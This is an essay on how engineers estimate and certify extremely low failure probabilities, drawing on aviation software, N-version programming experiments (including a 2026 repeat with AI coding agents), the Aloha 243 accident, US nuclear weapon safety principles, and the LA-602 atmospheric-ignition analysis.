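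Aviation authorities dealt with the problem by leaving software faults out of the billion-hour figure. Under the industry's guidance, developers were to follow and document good practice instead, on the grounds that nobody could estimate such low error rates with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the figure came from an analysis of what would make the aircraft safe enough, it had to cover failures from every cause, including design mistakes.

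### Multiplying small numbers

Engineers cannot prove by testing that a failure is one in a billion, but they can try to calculate its probability from parts that fail often enough to measure. If an aircraft has two independent channels, each a complete set of equipment for the same job, and each fails once in 10,000 flights, both should fail on the same flight only once in 100 million. The sociologist John Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces this use of redundancy to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann. Engineers first used redundancy to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, then found that it also let them claim levels of reliability that no laboratory test could demonstrate.

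Common-cause failures also invalidate this calculation. If they make up 1% of each channel's failures, the pair fails about once in a million flights. To reach one failure in a billion flights with channels this reliable, designers would need to keep shared causes below one in 100,000 of each channel's failures, however many channels they installed.

Aircraft have had failures of this kind. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after gliding out of the ash and landed at Jakarta. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots almost no control. Downer also mentions a Lockheed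 L-1011 that lost several engines because the same mechanics had serviced all three and left the oil seals out of each.

The calculated chance of a system failure depends heavily on whether the system's parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on every answer, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. Each version runs once a second and is wrong once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If nobody knows whether they fail independently, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

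Engineers also cannot establish whether the versions fail independently by measuring how often they fail together, because joint failures are too rare to measure. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and, unknown to anybody, fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would probably not show any joint failures. The engineers might then assume independence and conclude that the system was over 300 times safer than it was.

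### Twenty-seven programs for one job

An identical spare does not protect against a design mistake. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, the guidance computer shut down when its software produced a number too big for it to handle. The backup ran the same software, so it shut down too, and the rocket broke up. One possible remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same job and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Its supporters assumed that programmers who worked apart would make different mistakes.

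*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted program that had already been run on several million cases.

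Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, reports that two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if the programs failed independently.

This could happen without the students copying each other. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every program fails on one input in 1,000. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on one in a million. Now suppose instead that no program fails on 99% of inputs, but each fails a tenth of the time on the hard 1%. Each program still fails on one input in 1,000 overall, but two programs fail together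 on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of misdescribing it. An obvious weakness is that the programmers were students, most with only a few months' work experience. Later experiments found lower error rates, and The Shape of Code attributes the difference to the use of students in 1986. But other researchers also found that failures coincided, and Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how people develop the programs would do little to prevent coincident failures.

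In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 programs in three languages from the original specification. According to The Shape of Code, these programs made fewer errors than the students' did, but the errors still coincided. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 6 in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust, but the actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. The students and the agents worked from the same specification, which may itself lead programmers into the same mistakes, though the blog's author has not seen anybody test this.

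Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, using several different programs still improved reliability, though by far less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Designers can also treat disagreement between programs as a warning. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, two programs controlled the signals, and if they disagreed, the lights turned red. This works well for trains, which can safely stop, but it gives no warning when both programs make the same mistake.

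### Downer's explanation of airliner safety

The third-generation 737 rarely crashes, although nobody could have proved in advance that it would be this safe. Its record doesn't necessarily show that the engineers' calculations were right, or that similar calculations for nuclear reactors deserve the same trust.

Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that airliners are reliable because manufacturers keep new designs close to old ones, airlines build up enormous service experience, and engineers repeatedly fix the problems that experience reveals. Tests and models alone could not have made airliners this reliable, because even the most careful analysis can contain errors that nobody can detect beforehand. A novel reactor has no comparable history of use and correction, so the success of airliners is not evidence that the reactor's designers can predict how often it will fail.

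Downer developed part of this argument in an earlier study of one accident. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was at 24,000 feet on a short trip between Hawaiian islands when an eighteen-foot length of the cabin's upper skin tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, fell to her death. The pilots landed the aircraft with the passengers strapped into their seats in the open air.

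Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. If a crack grew, the straps were supposed to turn it aside so that a small flap of skin would open and let the air out gently. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, based on an estimate of the damage a broken engine blade might do. Engineers also believed that no crack could grow from invisible to 40 inches long between two inspections.

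On this aircraft the glue between overlapping sheets of skin had failed in places. Salt water got in, corrosion forced the sheets apart, and the rivets had to carry loads that the glue should have shared. Tiny fatigue cracks formed at one rivet hole after another along a row. Each was almost too small to see, but they suddenly joined into a single crack longer than 40 inches, and the tear straps could not stop it. The engineers were wrong about how fast a crack could grow, although their belief was reasonable and rested on laboratory experiments and decades of experience with aluminium aircraft.

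Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a false belief that engineers had good grounds to hold. He contrasts it with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a "normal accident", in which several trivial faults happen to combine in a way nobody could have anticipated, as at Three Mile Island. That exact combination will probably never recur, so engineers learn little from it. But a false belief about metal affects every aircraft whose designers relied on it, so the same accident can happen again until engineers discover the mistake and correct it across all of them. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, which fits the record of the Comet.

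Aloha 243 may have been foreseeable. The NTSB blamed the airline's deficient maintenance, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their skins crack. Aloha replied that it had complied with the FAA's rules and that its maintenance was not unusual. Downer finds it telling that the airline received few sanctions, if any, but regulators can be lenient for many reasons. A better inspection might well have saved this aircraft. Still, an inspector who thought that small cracks always grew slowly had less reason to look for them urgently, so the false belief mattered even if the maintenance was poor.

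The wider argument is harder to test because airliners get both careful analysis and long service, and it is difficult to say how much each contributes. A clean comparison would need a radically new airliner that relied on analysis alone, and the Comet is about the closest example. The 737 MAX also counts against advance analysis, since Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong. But it is a problem for Downer's argument too, because Boeing added MCAS partly to keep the new aircraft similar to the old one, so design stability evidently does not guarantee safety.

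If Downer is right, there is reason to distrust the precision of the claim that a reactor is safe, but he has not shown that any particular reactor is dangerous. The true risk could be lower than the calculated one if the analysts made cautious assumptions, but every kind of failure they leave out makes the total too low.

### What the calculations are still good for

Risk calculations can help engineers decide what to fix first, even if nobody should believe the total risk they produce. If an analysis estimates that a valve causes a failure once in 10,000 flights and a pump once in 10 million, the engineers should start with the valve. Both figures could be wrong by a factor of ten and the valve would still cause more failures. Downer accepts that engineers may find these methods useful as design tools, although he thinks they are awkward to use for predictions.

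Rankings can also be wrong, because the estimates are further off for some risks than for others. Suppose a single part fails once in 10 million flights, and a pair of redundant channels has a calculated failure rate of one in 100 million. The single part seems ten times more likely to fail. But if 1% of the channels' failures are shared, as in the earlier example, the pair fails once in a million flights and should rank first. Redundant systems will tend to rank too low, and a danger like volcanic ash won't appear at all if nobody has thought of it.

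By 2011 some engineers wanted to stop using probabilities for software, while others argued that software should still be certified, but without any figure, because nobody could demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both. Anyone choosing between two ways of building software has to judge which will lead to fewer accidents, and that is already a judgement about probability. They think a calculation is useful even if it shows only weak grounds for confidence before a system enters service, because society can then decide openly whether to accept the risk.

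They also argued that no single limit applies to all software. A nuclear protection system can in principle be a few lines of code, while air traffic control involves huge networks of interacting programs. For the simplest programs, engineers may be able to gather evidence that there are no faults at all. Suppose they are 99.9% sure that a program is perfect, and think that if it isn't, it will fail once in 1,000 uses. The chance of failure on the next use is then one in a million. Mathematical proofs can support such confidence, but a proof can contain mistakes or describe the real environment wrongly. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

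The safest response is to design the whole installation so that no complex program has to be extraordinarily reliable. Draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 times it was needed. Yet the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and the requirement for a reactor proposed twenty years later was one in a billion. If software can be credited with no better than one failure in 10,000 demands, designers can meet such requirements only by combining several systems, and the overall failure rate again depends on how often those systems fail together.

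## How nuclear weapons are kept from detonating by accident

A government that owns nuclear weapons wants them always to work when it orders their use and never to detonate otherwise. American weapon designers call this the always/never problem. The two demands conflict because any device that can block an accidental detonation can also block an intended one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a safety switch sticks in the safe position once in 1,000 ordered uses. Putting five such switches in each weapon makes an accidental detonation less likely, but about one weapon in 200 will fail when the president orders an attack. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, proposed an extra safety device for missile warheads. According to Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Army objected that another switch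 would make the warheads less reliable.

Earlier weapons largely avoided this conflict. Crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, so a crash or a fire could not cause a nuclear explosion. But as fear of a surprise attack grew, the armed forces wanted weapons that were ready for immediate use, and from the late 1950s manufacturers sealed the nuclear material inside. Switches then had to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion.

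### The Walske criteria

Military planners first tried to estimate how many accidental explosions the public would accept. One Pentagon study assumed people would tolerate them about as often as major natural disasters. Weaver reports that the study recommended limiting the chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs, but one in 125 per year for the less powerful atomic bombs.

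By the late 1960s, agencies were calculating the risk of accidental detonation in ways that nobody could compare. It was often unclear whether a figure referred to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Some analysts also included the chance that an accident would happen. If a weapon had a one-in-1,000 chance of detonating in a crash, and the crash had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, they could put the risk at one in a million.

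On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set common limits on the risk of accidental nuclear detonation in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission (letter quoted in Ullrich 2017, *Turning Point*). In normal environments, meaning the storage and handling conditions a weapon must survive in working order, the chance may not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal environments, such as fires and crashes, it may not exceed one in a million per accident. Both limits apply until the crew sends the "pre-arm signal", an early step towards deliberate use. After that, Walske allowed a one-in-1,000 chance that a bomb would go off early and endanger the aircraft that dropped it.

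The one-in-a-million limit assumes that an accident has already happened, so designers cannot meet it by relying on careful pilots to make accidents rare. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each weapon, and the United States had about 30,000 at the time. If each weapon just met the limit, the chance that at least one would detonate in ordinary handling during its lifetime was about one in 33,000.

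A second memo, from April 1968, dealt with the chemical explosive in a nuclear weapon, which can go off in a crash or fire. A weapon is one-point safe if, when this explosive starts to detonate at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT is at most one in a million. The memo, reprinted in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), also required that this safety come from the nuclear design itself and not from an added safety device. One-point safety does not stop the chemical explosion, which can still scatter plutonium over a wide area.

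### Thirty-two accidents

Sandia set up a safety department in 1968, and its engineers soon concluded that they could not tell from the accident record whether existing weapons met Walske's limits. Too few weapons had been in accidents, and the range of possible accidents was too wide.

Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused even a partial nuclear detonation. Suppose that every accident had the same chance $p$ of causing one. The reasoning that gave the limit for failure-free tests then gives:

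$$(1-p)^{32} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.09$$

Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion are compatible with a risk as high as about 9% per accident, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the risk is at most one in a million would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

The calculation also wrongly treats the accidents as equal trials. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, notes that in several early accidents the nuclear material was either not on board or not inside the weapon. Those accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, so they provide no evidence about sealed weapons. If, for illustration, they made up half of the 32, the upper limit for the rest would rise to 17%. The remaining accidents involved different designs and very different degrees of violence. A modern weapon may be far safer than the average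 of this group, but the record cannot show by how much.

The count of 32 depends on what qualifies as an accident. Weaver cites a tally of more than 30 accidents and lesser incidents between 1951 and 1960 alone.

### What the crashes taught

Nuclear weapons designers learned a good deal from accidents too. They could do so because none of the accidents caused the disaster they feared, a nuclear detonation.

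On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, found that the break-up and fall had defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. Only a simple low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", prevented a detonation. Jones added that shorted wires or human error had enabled this kind of switch on other flights. The other bomb may have come just as close. The National Security Archive's *Multi-Megaton Bomb Was Virtually "Armed" When It Crashed to Earth* (2014) describes a declassified Sandia report, which found that the impact had moved the bomb's switch to "armed". The impact also damaged the switch's contacts, and without that damage the bomb could have detonated.

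Some safety devices of the time were meant to unlock only when they sensed the conditions of a real attack, such as a fall from an aircraft. But a bomb also falls when the aircraft carrying it breaks up, which made Goldsboro a common-cause failure.

In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire, partly burning the five nuclear weapons on board. The weapons went from severe cold to intense heat, which their designers had not planned for. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, says that Sandia learned from such accidents to assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity could all occur in one accident, in the worst possible order.

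In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. The chemical explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on impact with the ground and scattered radioactive material. The Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. Two years later another B-52 crashed and burned near Thule air base in Greenland, and the fire destroyed its four bombs.

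The day after the Thule crash, the United States ended its airborne alert, which had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Ending these flights probably reduced the danger faster than any redesign could have. Walske sent his letter less than two months later.

### The burned boards

Before 1968, engineers estimated the risk with fault trees and increasingly elaborate computer models. The estimates relied on assumptions about what a weapon would do in a fire, including that the damage itself would make the weapon safe. Engineers expected soldered joints to melt and break the circuit, for example, and a short circuit to leave the weapon a dud. Plummer and Greenwood write that some of the assumptions had no technical basis.

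Sandia's safety department began exposing components to fires and other extreme conditions, and the results shocked even the safety engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new electrical connections. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, and an impact or a stray current could close switches that were supposed to stay open. The department displayed the damaged parts to Sandia's managers and visiting Pentagon officials in a "burned board room".

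Like the engineers who thought that cracks in a 737 would grow slowly, the weapon designers had relied on a false belief about materials. The weapon designers had less excuse, because they could have discovered their mistake at any time by heating the materials in a furnace. But Sandia found the error in a laboratory before it caused a nuclear explosion. This is good evidence that engineers can sometimes find a catastrophic flaw before it causes a disaster, although in this case they looked only after several crashes had prompted them to.

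### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

By 1972, Sandia's engineers had worked out an approach called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It makes safety depend on a few parts whose behaviour they can predict, so they no longer try to predict how every part of a damaged weapon would behave. The approach has three principles.

Isolation means keeping any energy that could cause a detonation away from the parts needed for one. Designers enclose these parts in a barrier. A completely sealed weapon would never work, so they also provide a way through the barrier, guarded by strong links, which are rugged mechanical locks that stay locked in an accident.

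Incompatibility means the signal for opening a strong link is unlike anything an accident could produce. Older switches ran on ordinary aircraft current, so a single damaged cable could operate them. A strong link opens only in response to a complex pattern, which the weapon does not contain until a crew deliberately arms it. If the link receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently.

Inoperability means that the weapon loses the ability to detonate before the barrier or the strong links fail. Designers achieve this with a weak link, a part essential for detonation that they deliberately make easier to damage than the strong links.

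Suppose that an aircraft carrying such a weapon crashes and its fuel catches fire. The flames damage the wiring, and electricity from the aircraft reaches the weapon in ways that nobody could predict. At this stage the weak link is still intact, so safety depends on the barrier and the strong links, which keep the electricity out. As the weapon heats up, the weak link melts and permanently stops working. The weapon can then no longer produce a nuclear detonation, even if the strong links later soften and fail and stray current gets through the barrier.

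Wolfgang calls this a "thermal race" and compares it to putting an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire. The comparison only works if both parts are exposed to the same heat. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the first generation of these devices the weak link was not always close to the strong link, so a local hot spot could have destroyed the strong link first. Designers now try to put the two links next to each other.

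### Safety without a list of accidents

Donnell says that a weapon must be safe in any accident, including one that its designers never considered. The designers cannot predict every accident and what it would do to the weapon, so they rely on basic physical properties, such as melting points, that stay the same from one accident to another. For example, they can know which of two materials will melt first in a fuel fire without knowing whether the fuel came from a bomber or a lorry.

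The method suits nuclear weapons because a detonation requires certain parts to work, and destroying any one of them reliably prevents it. Designers must still find every route by which energy could reach those parts. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) describes how Sandia searches for these routes. Analysts begin with the simplest combination of parts that could be dangerous. They ask what kinds of energy could set it off and where that energy might come from. Then they add one more feature of the design and ask again until they have covered the whole weapon.

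This replaces an endless list of accidents with a much shorter list of pathways. Someone could still miss a pathway, and Brewer claims only that the method needs "the fewest specific environment assumptions". But it is a big improvement on the earlier models, because an unforeseen accident now invalidates the argument only if it also opens an unforeseen pathway.

### Where the million comes from

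Sandia requires each strong link to have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in an accident. The chance that two both fail is then less than one in a million, provided their failures are independent. Under normal conditions, a third safeguard brings the figure to one in a billion. Wolfgang explains that a single device with a one-in-a-million failure rate would be much harder to build and almost impossible to verify, because the tests would use up far more parts than the weapons themselves needed.

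Even a failure probability of one in 1,000 is difficult to show. Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that one safeguard meets this requirement, and only for one set of conditions. Sandia's engineers acknowledge this, describing nuclear safety as "asserted" on the basis of physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement.

As with aircraft, multiplying the failure probabilities of two safeguards gives too low a figure if a shared cause can make both fail. If shared causes made up just 1% of each strong link's failures, the pair would fail about eleven times as often as Walske allowed. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, advises designers to use different materials, kinds of energy and design teams for each safeguard. He also warns that people tend to overestimate independence. For example, an inspector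 who trusts a colleague's work may only glance at it, and a factory may speed up production because it has added inspectors.

Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that teams working separately sometimes make the same mistakes. But strong links are small mechanical devices with a narrow job, so reviewers are more likely to find a shared fault in them than in a large computer program. Although nobody has measured it, the one-in-a-million figure is probably more reliable than a similar figure for complex software.

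### Reviewers with their own budget

Designers at Sandia have to prove that a weapon is safe, and reviewers try to show that they are wrong. The main internal reviewers belong to the safety department founded in 1968. It has its own funding and managers, reports directly to Sandia's executives and can question any aspect of safety from the first design to dismantlement. According to Plummer and Greenwood, the department lists the ways in which a weapon departs from the safety principles, and officials decide whether the weapon is acceptable.

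Other parts of the system had less of this independence. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the safety of the whole arsenal. Their 1990 report found that the armed service that would use a weapon always chaired two of the main groups reviewing it, and that most members of these groups usually came from the military too. An officer who delayed a weapon over a safety problem could damage his career.

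The Drell panel recommended "Red Teams" that would look for overlooked dangers in every weapon system. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could join its Red Team, and the team could take an unresolved dispute to the secretaries of defence and energy. The panel also wanted those who said a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof, so that a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

### Two decades of delay

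Sandia had its solution by 1972, but only 52% of American nuclear weapons had it in 1990. According to the Drell panel, the rest did not meet the criteria Walske had set in 1968.

To speed things up, Sandia engineers Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy had begun briefing officials on the risks in 1974, bringing burned circuit boards with them. Burr (2014) reports in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* that many military officials were hostile and thought the weapons were already safe enough. A senior Pentagon official who had once worked at Sandia reportedly answered, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

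The new devices went into newly built bombs from 1977, but the government did not begin to modify older weapons until 1984. Retrofitting was expensive, and many officials preferred to wait until new weapons replaced the old ones. Weaver says both the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories were reluctant. It was also easy to argue that the existing arrangements worked, because no nuclear weapon had exploded by accident.

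The Drell panel was most worried about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while they stood ready for take-off. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a parked bomber, could have scattered plutonium or caused a nuclear detonation. People had repeatedly raised concerns about the missile since 1974. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, took it off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the danger became public.

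The military also put performance ahead of safety in some new weapons. In 1983 the Navy chose a more easily detonated chemical explosive for the warheads of its Trident II missile because the safer kind was heavier. Using the safer kind would have meant a somewhat smaller yield, about 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. Navy officials argued that a submarine's isolation made the extra safety almost insignificant. The Drell panel found too little data to judge whether they were right and asked for a review before production continued.

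The panel's most troubling technical finding was that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than analysts had believed. For decades, analysts had studied accidental detonations with two-dimensional models. When faster computers let them use three dimensions, they found that the old models had been inadequate and sometimes misleading. The weapons had not changed, and no accident had revealed the problem.

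Drell and his colleagues thought that such calculations were useful for finding the biggest risks, but that nobody could confirm a figure such as one in a million for every contingency. They praised the safety record but warned against complacency, "no matter how successful—and lucky—a system has been".

Weapon safety improved after the Cold War as the government retired many older weapons. By 2012, according to Wolfgang, all modern American weapon systems followed Sandia's principles. Weaver reports that most participants at an independent workshop that year were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads and worried more about command, control and security.

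### How much was luck

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case that the people who ran the arsenal deserve less credit than the record suggests. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he applied a theory from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run if a system's parts can interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads faster than operators can stop it. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one also makes the system more complicated.

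The bomber crash at Thule was one of Sagan's examples. The Air Force had sent the bomber to circle the base so that, if communications failed, its crew could confirm that the early-warning radar was still standing and prevent a false alarm. If the crash had caused a nuclear explosion and destroyed the radar, commanders in the United States could have mistaken it for the start of a Soviet attack, on much stronger evidence than a communications failure alone.

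Sagan also found near misses that few outsiders had known about. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

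Sagan argues that organisations learn less from such events than they should, because the people involved have reasons to hide mistakes or present them as successes. Some of the later evidence supports him. Weaver quotes a public assurance, given after one of the 1960s accidents, that the chances of an accidental nuclear explosion were so remote "that they can be ruled out completely". Burr finds that Sandia's documentary about weapon safety, completed in 2010, toned down the hostile reception of the burned-board briefings and left out the problems of missile safety. Most published accounts of the safety principles also come from Sandia, which has an interest in presenting them well.

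Sagan's main opponents were the high-reliability theorists, a Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company to find out why these organisations had so few serious accidents. They pointed to constant training, backup systems, leaders who put safety first and a willingness to let junior staff with the right expertise make urgent decisions. On one carrier, a sailor who reported losing a tool on the flight deck received a commendation, even though aircraft had to divert to land while the crew searched for it. Sagan also counted Wildavsky, and Morone and Woodhouse, among the optimists.

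La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man. The Berkeley group had described how some organisations manage dangerous work unusually well, but never claimed that they could prevent every accident or that others could easily copy them. La Porte did not see the two theories as direct rivals. His defence is reasonable, but he concedes that good organisation alone cannot guarantee safety, which is what matters when a single failure is unacceptable.

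No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, but this doesn't settle the argument, because both sides expect long periods without a disaster. Near misses are more informative, but people can read them either way. The officer on the runway in Wisconsin could be an example of luck or of a system with enough alert people to catch a mistake. It helps to ask whether what prevented the disaster was there for that purpose. At Goldsboro, a safety switch worked as designed on one bomb, but the other was protected by damaged contacts that no designer had planned for, so only the first should count as a success for the safety system.

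Some near misses also go unnoticed, at least for a while. In 2008 a maintenance crew entered a missile silo at an air base in Wyoming to investigate a faulty sensor and found that a fire five days earlier had burned through cables leading to the missile. The warhead was undamaged.

Sandia's principles answer part of Perrow's objection by making safety depend on a few simple parts that do not have to act in an emergency. They do much less about the dangers that worried Sagan most, such as false warnings and mistaken orders. A strong link can block stray electricity from a burning aircraft, but it will let power through when it receives the correct signal, even if the crew sent that signal because of a false alarm.

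## Calculating the risk of an experiment that must not fail

Sandia's engineers could learn from burned circuit boards because a fire can damage a weapon without causing a nuclear explosion. Some dangers have no lesser accident to learn from. In 1942 the physicists planning the first atomic bomb asked whether it could set off nuclear reactions throughout the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They had to rely on calculation, because a small bomb that left the air intact would not have shown that a much larger one was safe.

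### Could a bomb ignite the air?

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, as they do in the Sun. Fusion requires enormous heat because nuclei repel each other. At a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller pointed out that the bomb would supply such heat. If nitrogen nuclei in the air began to fuse, they might heat the surrounding air until it fused too.

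J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that the two men thought they would need further experiments to rule out the danger. Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theorists at Los Alamos, did a quick calculation and found ignition extremely unlikely.

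Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in detail in a secret 1946 report, LA-602. It compares how fast very hot air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. But the hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and air is so transparent to these X-rays that they escape without heating the air nearby. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

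$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain from fusion}}$$

The reaction can spread only if this ratio falls below 1. Otherwise the air cools and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided fast enough to overcome their repulsion, and that every fusion released as much energy as the most dangerous reaction would. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the passage in which they called this "disquieting".

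The safety factor of 1.6 applies at a temperature far above the few million degrees to which bombs heat the air. To start the reaction that worried the physicists most, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature. This would have taken the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the bomb in the first nuclear test, Trinity, contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Electrons in such a large ball of hot air would also lose energy to the light around them, which would raise the safety factor further.

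Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still could not exclude a more complicated kind of burning than the one they had analysed. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. They recommended more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

LA-602 was written a year after Trinity, so it cannot show how carefully anyone had checked the danger before the test. Bethe insisted that the matter was settled by then. In a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that igniting the atmosphere never crossed his mind as he watched the explosion. He also recalled that in 1942 the same small group had expected an atomic bomb to ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, quite easily, and later found that it was very difficult. That mistake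 shows that excellent physicists could be badly wrong about a closely related question. But it made fusion look easier than it was, so it is no reason to think they underestimated the danger of igniting the air.

A particle accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, built partly for this purpose, provided the missing measurements in the 1950s. They showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The accelerator started work in 1952, the year the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb.

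### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

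This is poor evidence. Buck had no scientific background and was writing fourteen years after the test. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the calculations. LA-602 compares energy gains and losses but gives no probability. The number has also changed in retelling, with Horgan giving it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

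Compton may have had in mind a limit of about three in a million on the chance of destroying the planet, but there is no good evidence that anyone calculated a probability close to it. That limit would also have been strangely high, since Walske later allowed only a one-in-a-million chance that a single weapon would detonate in a crash. The figure still appeals to some people, including some AI researchers who want AI companies to calculate something similar.

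When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe was almost certainly right about the atmosphere. But a calculation can show that something is impossible only if the calculation is correct, and the weapons laboratories sometimes got theirs wrong.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. Los Alamos had predicted a yield equivalent to 4 to 8 megatons (million tons) of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times the middle of the predicted range. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

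The designers understood the general theory well, but their model of this particular bomb left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they expected only the lighter one, lithium-6, to contribute much to the explosion. But fast neutrons also broke apart the heavier one, lithium-7, which produced more fuel for fusion.

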